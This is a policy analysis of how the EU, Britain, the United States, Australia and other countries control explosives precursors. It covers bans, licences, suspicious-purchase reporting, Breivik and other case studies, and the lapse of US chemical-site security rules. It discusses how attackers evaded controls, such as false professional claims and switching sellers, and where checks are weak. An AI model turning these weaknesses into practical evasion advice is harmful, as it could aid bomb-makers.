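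This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The Commission gave no count, named no cases, and qualified the point about real names with the word "reportedly". It withheld details of incidents because they might expose weaknesses or damage prosecutions. Inquiries after attacks also begin with people whom the register failed to stop, so they would not include anyone who gave up when a shop asked for identification.

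The Commission also complained about delay, because the police cannot use a register to stop an attack if they see the entries too late. This was partly a fault in how countries ran their registers. If attackers bought chemicals in several places under their own names, the entries already contained a pattern that someone could have spotted. But to spot it before an attack, the authorities would have needed to collect every private purchase quickly in a single searchable register, then pick out a few attackers from all the householders and hobbyists. Such a register would have been far more intrusive than a book kept behind a shop counter.

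Trade was a motive as well as security. The legal basis for both Regulations is the treaty article on the EU's internal market, and the European Commission worried that firms could gain an unfair advantage by operating from countries with lenient rules, especially registers. More than 65 per cent of respondents to one of its consultations wanted further EU action on such distortions. The Commission also considered a milder option of keeping both licences and registers and recommending common guidelines for running them.

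From February 2021, Regulation 2019/1148 let each country choose between a ban and a licensing system. In November 2025, the European Commission's list of national measures showed a ban in 16 of the 27 member states and some form of licensing in eight. France and Slovenia adopted their bans in 2021. Portugal offers licences for one chemical and Sweden for four. The totals are approximate because the entries for Austria, Germany and Spain cite national laws without describing the regime, and Slovakia's still describes a licence and register scheme from 2014.

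When a country replaced its register with a ban, private buyers lost access to the stronger products but no longer had to give their names. If it chose licensing instead, they could still buy the products but had to undergo a background check. Both changes ended the access without permission that the register had allowed.

### Limits and licences

The present law restricts nine chemicals. It added sulphuric acid, which had been on the reporting list, and took over an existing restriction on ammonium nitrate from general EU chemicals law. A country may license private buyers only for nitric acid, hydrogen peroxide, sulphuric acid and nitromethane. The European Union ended licensing for four chlorates and perchlorates because it concluded that the public had no legitimate use for them at high strength. It also allows no licences for strong ammonium nitrate.

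Each chemical that a country may license has two concentration limits. Anyone may buy a product below the lower limit, and a licence can cover products up to the upper limit. The idea is that a weaker or different product could serve almost any private use of products above the upper limit.

| Product | Private buyer | Professional user |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical on the reporting list | May buy freely | May buy freely |
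| Restricted chemical, up to the lower limit | May buy freely | May buy freely |
| Between the two limits | Needs a licence, or cannot buy if the country has a ban | May buy after checks |
| Above the upper limit, or a chemical that no country may license | Cannot buy | May buy after checks |

In every row, the seller must report a purchase that looks suspicious.

The licensing authority weighs an applicant's need, record and storage plans, and considers whether a weaker product or another chemical would have a similar effect. The European Union now requires the authority to ask other member states about any convictions there, through a system that links national criminal records, and they have ten working days to reply. A club can also apply, and the authority should then look into the people who run it.

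A licence lasts at most three years and may be limited to a single purchase. During that time, holders may have to show that they still meet the conditions, and they must report any significant theft or loss within 24 hours. If the authority suspends or revokes a licence, it must tell the holder promptly unless doing so would jeopardise an investigation. The fee cannot exceed the cost of processing the application, and applicants can appeal against a refusal.

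These rules deal with some of the variation the Commission found in 2018, most clearly over criminal records, but still leave a lot to each country. The Regulation lists what officials must consider but does not set how much weight each point deserves, so one authority may accept a hobby as a need where another tells the applicant to use something weaker. Countries may recognise each other's licences but do not have to.

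The law also applied to products people already had at home. Private owners who had lawfully bought a newly restricted product before February 2021 could keep and use it for one more year. After that, possessing it without a licence was unlawful, and countries with a ban did not offer licences.

### The line between professional and ordinary users

The first law did not define a professional user, so sellers had to work out who was a member of the public. Companies and other organisations did not count as members of the public, so in effect any of them could buy a restricted chemical even if its work did not require one. The European Commission reported that people behind recent attacks had bought restricted precursors from ordinary suppliers by falsely claiming professional use.

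Under the 2019 law, whether a buyer counts as a professional user depends on purpose and need instead of legal form. A professional user must have a "demonstrable need" for the chemical in a trade, business or profession, and must not be buying it to pass on to someone else. A company that buys for a purpose unconnected with its business counts as a member of the public. In the law's preamble, the European Union says sellers should also turn away firms in trades that do not tend to use the chemical. A metal-plating workshop can therefore buy strong acid, but a travel agency should not be able to. Staff who handle the products at work need the same licence as anyone else to use them at home.

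The supplier asks for the end-user declaration, proof of identity from someone entitled to represent the customer, and a tax or registration number if the firm has one. On the EU's model form, the customer also promises to pass the product on only to buyers who make a similar declaration. Suppliers can look up a tax number on a Commission website, which for some countries also shows the associated name and address.

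A regular customer does not have to repeat the check for a year unless an order differs significantly from earlier ones. This spares a workshop with steady needs a lot of paperwork and directs the seller's attention to unusual orders.

These checks depend on a shop assistant's judgement of which chemicals a trade needs. A tax number shows that a business exists, but not that it will use the chemical as it says. The seller must still decide whether the buyer's story is plausible, as in the arsenic trade of the 1850s, but can now compare it with documents. An honest tradesman with no registration number may find it harder to convince a cautious shop than a dishonest buyer with a registered company would.

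The new checks also changed whose details sellers record. Under the old registers, sellers in six countries wrote down the names of private buyers. Now, suppliers throughout the EU keep details of professional users, and of private licence holders in countries that issue licences. The EU justifies keeping these details for 18 months partly on the grounds that someone may make a bomb long after buying the ingredients. A farmer or plater can still buy the chemicals but has less privacy than before. Private buyers in countries with a ban can no longer buy them, so almost no record of them is kept.

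### Shops, websites and marketplaces

Sellers can apply these rules only if they know which products the rules cover. The European Commission found in 2018 that retailers often expected their suppliers to identify and label the relevant products. But manufacturers thought the labelling rules did not apply to them because they did not sell to the public. British research had found that many retailers did not know they stocked precursors. The current law requires each firm in the supply chain to tell the next that a product is restricted, for example on the label or in the safety data sheet. Shops must also be able to show inspectors that their staff know which products contain precursors.

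Online sales had been a larger gap in the 2013 law, which did not mention them explicitly. Some websites sold restricted chemicals without asking whether the buyer was a private person or had a licence, which gave them an advantage over shops that followed the rules. A 2010 study estimated that online sales made up only 0.5 per cent of sales to the public, but the European Commission thought the share had probably grown since. In the Commission's public consultation, 77 per cent of respondents were concerned about internet sales, mainly because sellers find it hard to identify buyers and spot suspicious purchases.

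Online sellers now have the same duties as shops. They must verify a private buyer's identity and licence, which a courier can do at the door. With the buyer's consent, the seller can also check the licence with the authority that issued it. Marketplaces, the websites on which other firms sell, must tell those firms what the law requires and help them comply, perhaps by providing a tool for verifying licences. They do not have to check buyers' identities or licences themselves.

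A marketplace, like a shop, must also look for suspicious purchases and report them. The European Union added that this should not amount to a general duty to monitor users, and that a marketplace with reasonable procedures is not liable for what it misses. These limits protect the privacy of people who shop online for other things. They also mean that a marketplace does not have to establish buyers' identities, even though it has the widest view of purchases across many sellers.

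### Why so few people applied

Before 2018, most countries with licensing received only a few applications a year, mainly for three substances. The low number could mean that ordinary users hardly missed the stronger products, that they had switched to something else, or that the application put them off.

Low need could plausibly explain why some chemicals attracted few licence applications. EU legislators thought the public had no legitimate use for strong chlorates and perchlorates. But when the British Home Office was planning its own scheme in 2013, it guessed that at least 525 people would apply, so officials there evidently expected more demand than most licensing countries had.

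Switching to other products probably explains much of this. Most householders should be able to buy a weaker product without noticing the law. Authorities also consider alternatives when they decide on an application, so anyone who could manage with the weaker grade has little reason to apply for the stronger one. These people have perhaps lost only a little convenience.

Deterrence is harder to measure because the figures don't include people who were put off applying. A hobbyist who wants one bottle a year may decide that a licence isn't worth the fee, the criminal-record check and the wait. Some licence holders would also have had trouble buying the products. Some licensing countries told the European Commission that consumers had significant difficulty finding restricted products on the market, and national authorities reported that some firms had stopped selling them. When so few customers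 are allowed to buy a product, shops have little reason to stock it, which in turn gives people less reason to apply for a licence.

Some people may also have bought restricted chemicals without a licence, either because they didn't know they needed one or because the website didn't ask for it. A low number of applications is therefore good evidence that licensing was cheap for governments to run, but poor evidence that it was only a small burden on ordinary users. It is even weaker evidence about security, because the figures don't distinguish an attacker who stayed away from a gardener who lost interest.

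Better figures should exist by now, because since February 2022 each EU country has had to send the European Commission a yearly count of licence applications and licences issued, with the most common reasons for refusal. If most licences were refused because safer alternatives existed, that would support the view that people can switch. The counts leave out everyone who never applied. To learn about them, a government would have to survey former buyers or compare sales before and after the restriction.

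### Britain's licence

Britain began licensing under the first EU Regulation and kept its scheme after leaving the EU. In March 2015 it amended the Poisons Act 1972 to combine the rules on explosives precursors with its older controls on poisons. A member of the public now needs a licence to import, acquire, possess or use any regulated explosives precursor or poison, including strychnine, cyanides and arsenic compounds. Possessing one without a licence, or selling one to a private buyer who has no licence, carries up to two years in prison.

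The May 2023 version of the Home Office's *Licensing for home users of poisons and explosive precursors* shows that Britain has kept the original scheme's background check, health check and three-year term. Applicants first answer questions online to establish whether they need a licence. A licence costs £39.50 and ends early if the holder's identity document expires. Renewal costs the same and involves the same checks.

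Sulphuric acid is sold as a drain cleaner, and Britain began requiring a licence for the strong grade in July 2018, before the EU restricted it. Officials automatically refuse an application, and keep the fee, if a safer alternative exists for the stated use. The guidance lists unblocking pipes and most other cleaning among these uses. The licence requirement therefore amounts to a ban for a householder with a blocked sink, and a licence is a realistic option only for people with a more specialised use, such as etching metal.

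Checks continue after the Home Office grants a licence. Holders must tell it at once about a change in their mental health, or a problem with drugs or alcohol, that might affect their ability to keep the chemicals safely. They must also report new convictions and cautions, including motoring offences but not parking fines. Applicants who are not British citizens need a certificate from the police in their own country describing any criminal record. Citizens of other European Economic Area countries who live outside Great Britain must supply a new certificate every six months.

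The British government also keeps applicants' data for 25 years, partly so that it can check whether someone has held a licence before, according to the Home Office's privacy notice, *Explosives precursors and poisons licensing*. It may share the data with police, security partners and foreign governments to assess an applicant's suitability. Someone who applies at 30 and gives up the hobby at 33 will still be on file at 54. That is a long time to keep data on applicants, most of whom officials have vetted as harmless. The period is not directly comparable with the 18 months for which European sellers keep their records, because EU law leaves the storage of licence applications to general data-protection rules.

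In October 2023 Britain added hexamine to its lists of regulated chemicals, along with hydrochloric acid, phosphoric acid and ammonium nitrate above set strengths. These four additions brought the number of regulated explosives precursors to twelve, compared with nine in the EU. Hexamine is only on the EU's reporting list, and the two acids are on neither of the EU's lists. Britain also added several poisons at the same time, including some compounds of arsenic and mercury.

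British law now covers more chemicals than EU law, but it is less strict about some of them. The EU allows no private licence for strong ammonium nitrate, chlorates or perchlorates, whereas in Britain people can apply to the Home Office for a licence for any of these. Few private uses are likely to qualify, however, because the Home Office automatically refuses applications where alternatives exist.

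The EU Regulation has applied in Northern Ireland since February 2021. A Home Office licence does not cover explosives precursors there, so a licensed hobbyist who moves from Liverpool to Belfast has to apply again under a separate scheme. In May 2025 the Northern Ireland Office (2025) was still consulting on the changes to local regulations needed to implement the EU law in full. A person in Great Britain who orders a regulated product from a Northern Irish supplier must show a Home Office licence, according to the guidance in *Control of explosives precursors in Northern Ireland*.

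### An overdue evaluation

The 2019 Regulation required the European Commission to evaluate it by 2 February 2026 and report to the European Parliament and national governments. On its web page about the law, the Commission still described the evaluation as under way in September 2026, seven months after the deadline. The EU therefore has no official verdict yet on whether it was right to abolish registers, or on what the stricter checks on professional users have achieved.

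The European Commission decided to revise the law before it had finished evaluating it. Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, reproduces the July 2024 announcement in its entry *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*. In the announcement, the Commission promised to address "the shortcomings identified by the evaluation" and raised the possibility of covering other high-risk chemicals that people could misuse in attacks. A public consultation followed from March to June 2025. On the page introducing it, *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, the Commission asked how well the Regulation was working, what it cost and how it affected fundamental rights. It also asked how great a threat alternative precursors posed and how to control them, so officials were evidently still concerned about substitution.

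Under the present law, the Commission can respond to substitution by changing the strength limits of restricted chemicals and adding others to the reporting list, immediately if the matter is urgent. But it needs a new law to restrict another chemical across the EU. When governments and the Parliament negotiated the first Regulation, they were reluctant to let the Commission add restrictions without their approval. A single country can act sooner by restricting a chemical on its own territory, but the Commission may order it to withdraw the measure. Requiring a new law for EU-wide restrictions slows the response to a new threat, but it also prevents the Commission from taking another household product away from the public on its own authority.

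The plans have since become firmer. In its security strategy *ProtectEU* (2025), the European Commission said it would review the rules to include high-risk chemicals, and its counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026 lists the review among its key actions. If the EU extends the rules to chemicals that are dangerous without exploding, its law will come closer to Britain's, which already covers poisons and explosives precursors under the same licence.

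## Do sellers' reports of suspicious purchases catch attackers?

Sellers' reports have led police to people who were gathering bomb ingredients, but nobody knows what share of attackers police catch this way. Reporting matters most for chemicals that stay on open sale, such as acetone, because it is the only EU-wide check on who buys them.

### From the shop counter to the police

The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) tell sellers to treat a purchase as suspicious if, after weighing everything relevant, they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will use the chemical to make explosives illegally. Warning signs include nervousness, large amounts of cash, not knowing what the product is normally used for, and asking for unusual packaging or delivery. One sign may be enough to justify a report but doesn't oblige the seller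 to make one. The Commission shares some further guidance on suspicious behaviour only with its expert committee on precursors.

The seller may refuse a suspicious purchase, but can also complete the sale and report it afterwards, especially if staff think the customer could be dangerous. The first EU law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 98/2013* (2013), required a report "without undue delay", and the current law requires one within 24 hours of the seller deciding that the purchase is suspicious. The European Commission also advises sellers to review past sales every week or month, so a report can be on time and still arrive weeks after the customer has left with the product.

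Sellers report to a national contact point in the country where the purchase took place. In Belgium this is part of the Federal Police, according to FPS Economy, the Belgian economics ministry. The seller sends whatever might help, such as the customer's name, the products and amounts, and the time of sale. For a shop sale, this may also include a physical description, security-camera footage, and the make and registration of the customer's car.

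The usefulness of a report depends partly on the product. A seller of a restricted chemical already has the buyer's identity on record. Customers don't have to show identification for products on open sale, so the seller may be able to report only details such as a tattoo or a blue van.

Online sellers can't see whether a customer is nervous, so the European Commission suggests that they use software to search orders for the names of precursors, for worrying combinations, and for several small purchases by one customer that add up to a large one. It recommends that trained staff review the results to avoid errors. It also encourages sellers and contact points to set up a "feedback loop", so sellers learn which reports were useful and can adjust what they look for.

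Each EU country decides how its police follow up a report. EU law sets no common period for keeping reports, but its directive on police data requires each country to set time limits for deleting personal data or reviewing whether to keep it.

### Voluntary reporting in the United States

American federal law puts no general duty on shops to report suspicious purchases of precursors, so the authorities ask them to do it voluntarily. Under the FBI's Tripwire programme, agents visit businesses whose products an attacker might want, describe what a suspicious customer looks like, and leave a number to call. According to the National Academies, the FBI has approached suppliers of swimming pools, spas and beauty salons, while ATF has concentrated on farm suppliers. Joint campaigns with industry go back to Be Aware for America, which started in 1995, the year of the Oklahoma City bombing.

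The FBI's contacts with companies lapse if nobody renews them. In February 2011 its headquarters told field offices to get back in touch with companies in their areas. A spokesman described this to Good Morning America as a "reengagement", meant to check that companies were still on alert.

Trade groups told a National Academies committee that in some industries more than 90 per cent of businesses took part in voluntary programmes. But these were mainly manufacturers, chemical distributors and farm suppliers. The committee saw the least oversight among ordinary shops and websites, many of which may not know that they sell precursors.

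### Two reports that worked

Khalid Aldawsari, a 20-year-old Saudi student in Lubbock, Texas, tried to buy a chemical online in early 2011. The supplier, Carolina Biological Supply, reported the $435 order to the FBI on 1 February, according to the Lincoln Daily News (2012). He had asked for the order to be delivered to a freight company, Con-way, which would hold it for him. Con-way thought the order didn't look commercial and also called the police.

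According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi Student Sentenced to Life in Prison* (2012), the supplier questioned Aldawsari, who falsely replied that he was associated with a university and wanted the chemical for personal research off campus. He then cancelled the order and placed one with another company. Agents found that he had been researching targets, including dams and the Dallas home of former president George W. Bush, and that his journal described years of planning. They arrested him about three weeks after the first report. A jury convicted him in June 2012, and he received a life sentence.

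The case shows how much sellers can contribute. The federal prosecutor said Aldawsari "may well have gone undetected" without them. Two firms noticed different things about one order, and both called the authorities. But he had already bought two other ingredients in December 2010 without being stopped. CBS News' *Texas bomb plot* reports that he ordered under his real name and contact details, which made the investigators' job easier. When one company started asking questions, he went to another, so a refusal without a report might have delayed him by only a few days.

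In the German case, according to press reports, staff at a DIY store in the Frankfurt area alerted police in spring 2015 to a couple who had bought an unusually large amount of hydrogen peroxide under a false name. Police traced the couple, watched them and arrested them at the end of April. They found a pipe bomb in the couple's home, and the authorities called off a cycle race due to pass nearby on 1 May, which officials suspected was the target. In 2016 a court convicted the husband over the bomb and other weapons but did not find it proved that he had planned an attack. The store's report led police to a bomb despite the false name, but it is less certain that it prevented an attack on the race than headlines suggested.

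### The Oslo tip

In Norway, customs officers supplied the tip about Anders Behring Breivik, and it reached the security service almost eight months before his attack. In late 2010 Norway joined Project Global Shield, in which customs services from more than 70 countries watched for shipments of explosives precursors. Norwegian customs found that a man had imported one of the chemicals from a company in Poland. A customs official then decided to search the national register of foreign payments for anyone else who had paid the same company. The search found 63 payments by 41 people in 2010, including Breivik.

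Customs sent the list to the Norwegian Police Security Service (PST) on 3 December 2010. In a review of its own conduct published in 2012, PST reported that staff had looked up the man who imported the chemical, found nothing on him, and not looked up any of the other 41 names. PST had no guidelines for handling Global Shield tips and did not settle who was responsible for them until late April 2011. In May an official closed the file with a code meaning that no action was needed. In a written answer published by Stortinget, Norway's parliament, the finance ministry said PST had seen no reason to investigate further, which gives the misleading impression that someone had assessed the names.

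PST then worked out what it would have found if it had checked all 41. Its own intelligence register listed one of them, who was not Breivik. Police records mentioned about half. Three people stood out for links to explosives: a 15-year-old who had set off a small charge, a 17-year-old who had reportedly phoned a farm supplier to ask about bomb-making materials, and a woman who had reportedly resold chemicals to minors. Others stood out because they owned many guns or had a record of violence or threats. Breivik had a fine for graffiti, a conviction for drink-driving on a moped, a dropped financial case and permits for two rifles. His payment to the Polish company was only 122 kroner, and the list didn't show what he had bought.

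Keeping Breivik's name on file might not have helped either. PST's rules allowed it to hold a name for up to four months while it tested a suspicion. Without new information, it would have had to delete his entry in early April 2011, before he bought his fertiliser in May.

PST thought Breivik's fertiliser purchase offered a better chance of catching him. He had set up a firm, Breivik Geofarm, and moved to a farm, so he looked like a professional user. PST already visited exporters of sensitive goods and asked them to report odd customers, and its review says it could have done the same with fertiliser sellers. A seller might then have reported him, an officer might have visited the farm, and the visit might have exposed the bomb factory. Each step is speculative, and PST did not examine whether anything about the sale should have made the seller suspicious.

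A security service has an interest in concluding that its mistake made no difference, but the independent inquiry, though harsher, did not contradict PST. The 22 July Commission's *Introduction with conclusions* criticised PST's weak routines for handling tips. It noted that the customs message also included concerns from the civil protection directorate and the postal service, and that PST had not connected them. It concluded that PST could have become aware of Breivik before the attack if it had worked better and looked more widely, but found no grounds for saying that PST could and should have prevented the attack.

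The 22 July Commission had expected to spend much of its time on the balance between surveillance and freedom, but it found that the rules already allowed PST to register the tip. Secrecy rules in other agencies were more of an obstacle. The commission called it inconsistent that PST needed stronger suspicion to obtain customs records than to begin a secret search.

### Why most reports are wrong

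Even a very good reporting system will mostly report innocent people, because attackers are rare. Suppose the public makes a million purchases of precursors in a year, ten of them by attackers, and sellers report 80 per cent of the attackers' purchases and 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones. Police would then receive 8 true reports and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 reports would be right.

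The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | True reports | False reports | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Only 10,000 purchases, ten by attackers | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| Only 10,000 purchases, one by an attacker | 0.8 | 10 | 7% |
| Sellers flag 0.01% of innocent purchases | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Sellers flag every attacker, but also 1% of innocent purchases | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
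| Half of shops don't know they sell precursors | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |

Shrinking the pool of buyers helps most, which is one argument for combining reporting with a ban or a licence. The gain is smaller if the restriction also keeps most attackers out of the legal market (third row), but in that case the restriction itself has already made it harder for them to get the materials.

Shop assistants make fewer false reports when they ask what a product is for, because the answers clear many customers who would otherwise look odd. Telling nervous staff to report anything unusual increases false reports. In the fifth row, police gain two true reports but have to deal with 9,000 more false ones.

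Combining reports could help even more. Suppose each of a million people buys twice, from different shops, and ten of them are attackers. If the two shops' judgements are independent, both will flag about six of the attackers but only about one innocent person. Most buyers reported twice would then be attackers. In practice the judgements aren't fully independent, because someone who is shy and pays cash may look suspicious in every shop. Contact points also can't easily match reports when the product is on open sale and the buyers gave no names. The National Academies considered it difficult to track purchases from several sellers, whether in shops or online.

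PST's investigation after the Oslo attack gives some idea of the real proportions. It looked into the companies Breivik had dealt with and decided to contact 139 people, 29 of them from the customs list. Twelve raised some concern. Five of these were interested in fireworks, one had imported chemicals to make drugs, and one had imported large amounts for a business. PST paid particular attention to two people suspected of buying chemicals for explosives, and police arrested one of them. Those two are 1.4 per cent of the 139, close to the starting case in the table, although PST found these people through payment records rather than sellers' suspicions.

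Published totals for chemical reports are scarce. The yearly figures that EU countries send the European Commission include the number of reports, but not how many were right. Reports of odd transactions by banks and other firms offer a rough comparison. FIU-Nederland's *Annual review 2024*, from the Dutch office that receives these reports, counts almost 3.5 million, up from just over 2 million the year before. Meanwhile, the number of transactions the office declared suspicious fell from 180,578 to 118,408. Some of those declarations may have been based on earlier reports, and a suspicious transaction is not a proven crime. Still, the large increase in reports did not bring a matching increase in useful leads.

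Whether a system with 1 per cent accuracy is worth having depends on what follows a report. Police can check a thousand people against their records quickly, and the people concerned may never know, but such a check would have missed Breivik. Visiting a thousand homes is a serious intrusion and takes a lot of police time. PST said that contacting people on this scale took considerable resources, and it questioned how far a security service should go in investigating people when it has no other reason to suspect them.

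### What success stories leave out

Neither the Texas case nor the Frankfurt case shows how often reporting works. The detection rate is the number of attackers whom sellers reported divided by the number who bought from them. Police know part of the first number, but the second is unknown because it includes people who bought ingredients unnoticed and then gave up, failed, or were caught in some other way. Ten attackers reported in ten years could be ten out of twelve or ten out of a hundred.

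Police also cannot work out the detection rate from the accuracy of the reports. In the last row of the table, half of all shops do not know that they sell precursors. Sellers therefore miss six attackers out of ten instead of two, but police see only that they receive half as many reports, of which the same share are right.

Test purchases avoid this problem because the authorities know how many suspicious purchases took place. An inspector posing as a customer shows some of the warning signs and records what the shop does. If 20 shops each receive one visit and five report it, the estimated detection rate for that kind of customer is 25 per cent, but with so few visits the true rate could be from about 10 to 50 per cent. The National Academies noted that European authorities have used mystery shoppers to give retailers and regulators feedback.

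A good test has to check that the report reaches the contact point, because counting refusals doesn't measure reporting. A shop may turn a customer away and tell nobody, or make the sale and report it within the day, as the guidelines allow. Tests also show only how shops respond to the behaviour the inspector acts out, so a shop that reports a nervous man with a roll of banknotes might still serve a calm one who says he runs a farm.

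The evidence on retailers' awareness suggests that 80 per cent is a generous assumption. In 2018, more than three years after reporting became compulsory, the European Commission listed "insufficient awareness along the supply chain" among the causes of continued misuse. A shop that doesn't know it stocks precursors, like many of the British retailers in the earlier research, has no reason to report anyone. Repeated test purchases, with published results, would show whether the current law's duties to inform shops and their staff have worked.

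## Can checks on suppliers spare ordinary buyers?

Governments depend less on shop assistants to screen buyers if they control a chemical before it reaches a shop. Security rules for factories, warehouses and exporters help to keep bulk stocks from thieves and foreign weapons programmes. These rules mostly monitor workers and professional users, and householders never notice them. But the rules do little to stop an attacker who buys a few bottles at a counter, so several governments have added checks on buyers.

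### Guarding chemical sites in the United States

A law of October 2006 required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set security standards for high-risk chemical sites. The resulting programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, began in 2007. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, ran it in its later years. GAO's *Chemical Security*, an audit from September 2026, describes how it worked.

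A site had to report its holdings if it held more than a set amount of any of about 300 listed chemicals. Some were on the list because a release could poison the neighbourhood, and others because a thief could turn them into a weapon. CISA then estimated how much harm an attack could do, based mainly on the amounts and concentrations of the chemicals. In 2023 about 45,000 American sites made, used or stored hazardous chemicals, and CISA rated about 3,200 of them, or 7 per cent, as high-risk.

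Each high-risk site wrote a security plan to meet 18 standards on matters such as fences, access, computer security and staff. The standards set goals, and firms chose how to reach them. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years, and CISA could order a firm to correct any failings.

Firms also had to check that nobody with unescorted access to sensitive areas, including contractors and visitors, was on the federal terrorist watchlist. The checks began at the riskiest sites in December 2015 and at the rest in July 2019. A firm could send names and dates of birth to CISA or rely on a federal credential whose holders the government already vets, such as the transport workers' card. When the programme ended, CISA was continuously vetting about 500,000 people, almost nine times the number of explosives workers' records that ATF held in 2004.

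DHS told GAO that the vetting had identified 13 people on the watchlist, or about one in 38,000 of those vetted. It cost the government only around $500,000 a year, though firms had their own costs. Being on the watchlist does not prove that someone was planning anything, and neither DHS nor GAO said what happened to the 13. The count also leaves out anyone the check deterred, as does ATF's small number of permit denials.

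### What ended in July 2023

Congress never made the programme permanent. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Statutes* lists extensions in 2014, in 2019 and twice in 2020, the last running to July 2023. That month the House of Representatives voted 409–1 to extend it for another two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). The head of a chemical distributors' association later told the trade publication 3E that one senator had held up the bill for unrelated policy reasons.

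Since its legal authority expired on 28 July 2023, CISA has been unable to require a site to report its chemicals, follow its security plan or accept an inspection. The inspectors' union said CISA had cancelled upcoming inspections and moved about 100 inspectors to a voluntary programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*.

The chemical industry wanted the rules back, and a member of the House tried to restore them through an amendment to the annual defence bill. In January 2025 the White House's regulatory office approved withdrawing a planned revision of the standards, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Announces Withdrawal of CFATS NPRM* (2025). In September 2026, more than three years after the lapse, GAO still described the programme as discontinued.

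Nobody has measured how the lapse affected security. CISA officials told GAO in June 2026 that they had not assessed it. GAO's auditors wanted to analyse the programme's old records but found that CISA no longer kept them in a form the auditors could rely on.

The best figures are early estimates in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* by Murray (2023), the official in charge of chemical security at CISA. Murray wrote that CISA had been vetting about 9,000 names and inspecting about 160 sites a month, and that more than a third of the inspections had found security gaps. Murray also estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals in the first four months without CISA knowing. These numbers come from an agency that was urging Congress to renew its programme, but the monthly workloads are at least simple counts.

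Murray also thought that CISA would "likely" have found someone on the watchlist during those four months, but the chance was roughly even. It was a little over 40 per cent if the 13 matches were spread evenly from December 2015, and about 65 per cent if they all came after the vetting reached every site in 2019. On the same assumptions, CISA would have found between 6 and 11 more people by late November 2026.

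Firms can keep their fences and guards without a federal rule, and CISA encourages them to, but they can't check workers against the watchlist themselves. Six chemical companies and three trade associations told GAO that losing this vetting was their biggest security problem since the lapse. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer it as a voluntary service. DHS refused, citing privacy, legal complications and a lack of resources. CISA officials said a voluntary scheme could attract far more than the original 3,200 sites, and so collect personal details from many more workers.

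The voluntary help that remained has also shrunk. CISA had 214 people working on chemical security in fiscal 2024 and 52 a year later, and it stopped most visits to individual sites. Any change in security since 2025 could therefore come from the staff cuts as much as from the end of the rules.

### The fertiliser plan that never took effect

The site standards protected ammonium nitrate in a depot but did not control who bought it. In December 2007 Congress told DHS to regulate sales as well. DHS's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011) set out a draft rule. Anyone who wanted to sell ammonium nitrate, or buy more than a threshold weight, would apply to register with DHS, which would check the name against the terrorist watchlist and normally decide within 72 hours. At each sale the seller would verify the buyer's registration number and photo identification, then keep a record for two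 years. Violations could bring fines of up to $50,000 each.

DHS called this registration, but it was in effect a licence, because buyers would have needed approval in advance. It would have fallen mainly on professional users such as farms, golf courses, landscapers and mines. DHS estimated that there were between 64,950 and 106,200 buyers but only 2,486 to 6,236 sellers, so including buyers made the scheme many times larger. DHS estimated the cost at between $300 million and $1.04 billion over ten years, with 55 to 80 per cent of that coming from checks at the point of sale.

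To judge whether the rule was worth the money, DHS valued the harm from the Oklahoma City bombing at $1.35 billion. At an average cost of $95.5 million a year, the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one such attack every 14 years. At DHS's lowest cost estimate, it would need to prevent one every 31 years, and at the highest, one every 9 years. DHS did not estimate how many attacks the rule would prevent, and a watchlist check can stop only people the government already suspects.

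Some firms and individuals who commented on an earlier outline objected that farmers without computers would have to travel to register. Explosives companies and others that already held licences did not want another. Many commenters expected prices to rise and farmers to switch fertilisers, but they disagreed about whether the alternatives suited every crop. Switching would hurt firms that sell ammonium nitrate, but it might improve security more than the checks would, by leaving less of the chemical in barns and depots.

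DHS does not seem to have explained publicly why it never finished the rule. Workload may have been an early cause. Chemical Facility Security News (2008), a specialist blog, suggested that DHS had put the site standards first and that the same officials were handling both. In August 2015 DHS was still reviewing the comments it had received in 2011, according to Medill National Security Zone's *Congress pushes for rules on explosive fertilizer* (2015).

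Defining ammonium nitrate was harder. Congress had left DHS to decide how much of the chemical a mixture must contain before the rule applied. DHS risked regulating harmless products if it set the threshold too low, or missing products that people could use to make weapons if it set it too high. In June 2019, it was still asking for comments on the definition, after a national laboratory had tested whether people could make weapons from products on the market (DHS, 2019).

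The delay has left the whole scheme without force, because the 2007 law's main prohibitions take effect only six months after DHS issues a final rule. In September 2025, CISA still called the plan "proposed" on its web page *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*. Some states passed their own rules in the meantime, but buyers can avoid them by crossing a state line.

### Australia, Canada and Singapore

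Three other countries did put controls on buyers into force, in different ways. The table shows whom each system monitored when the National Academies reviewed it.

| System | Duties of suppliers | Duties of buyers | Who is monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: ammonium nitrate | Licence, secure storage, records of use | Licence to use or store it | Everyone with a licence |
| Australia: 15 other precursors | Voluntary checks on staff, stock and customers | Prove identity if the seller follows the code | Staff and customers of firms that take part |
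| Canada: listed precursors | Government approval to sell | Show photo identification and state the purpose | Sellers and every buyer |
| Singapore: listed precursors | Licence, record of every transaction | Licence before possessing the chemical | Every seller and lawful owner |

Australia's states license ammonium nitrate under rules they agreed with the federal government in 2006. Firms that transport it or store more than a small amount must undergo a background check every year, submit to inspections and have a security plan. The rules also apply to users, so a farmer with a shed full of the fertiliser has duties similar to a warehouse's.

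For other precursors, Australia relied on firms to cooperate. Federal and state governments worked with industry to identify 96 chemicals of concern, and in July 2013 they introduced a voluntary code for the 15 highest-priority ones. It asks firms to appoint someone responsible for security, check new employees' backgrounds, track stock, verify customers' identities and report problems to a national hotline. Both the customer's privacy and the security benefit therefore depend on which shop the customer uses, and an attacker can look for one that ignores the code.

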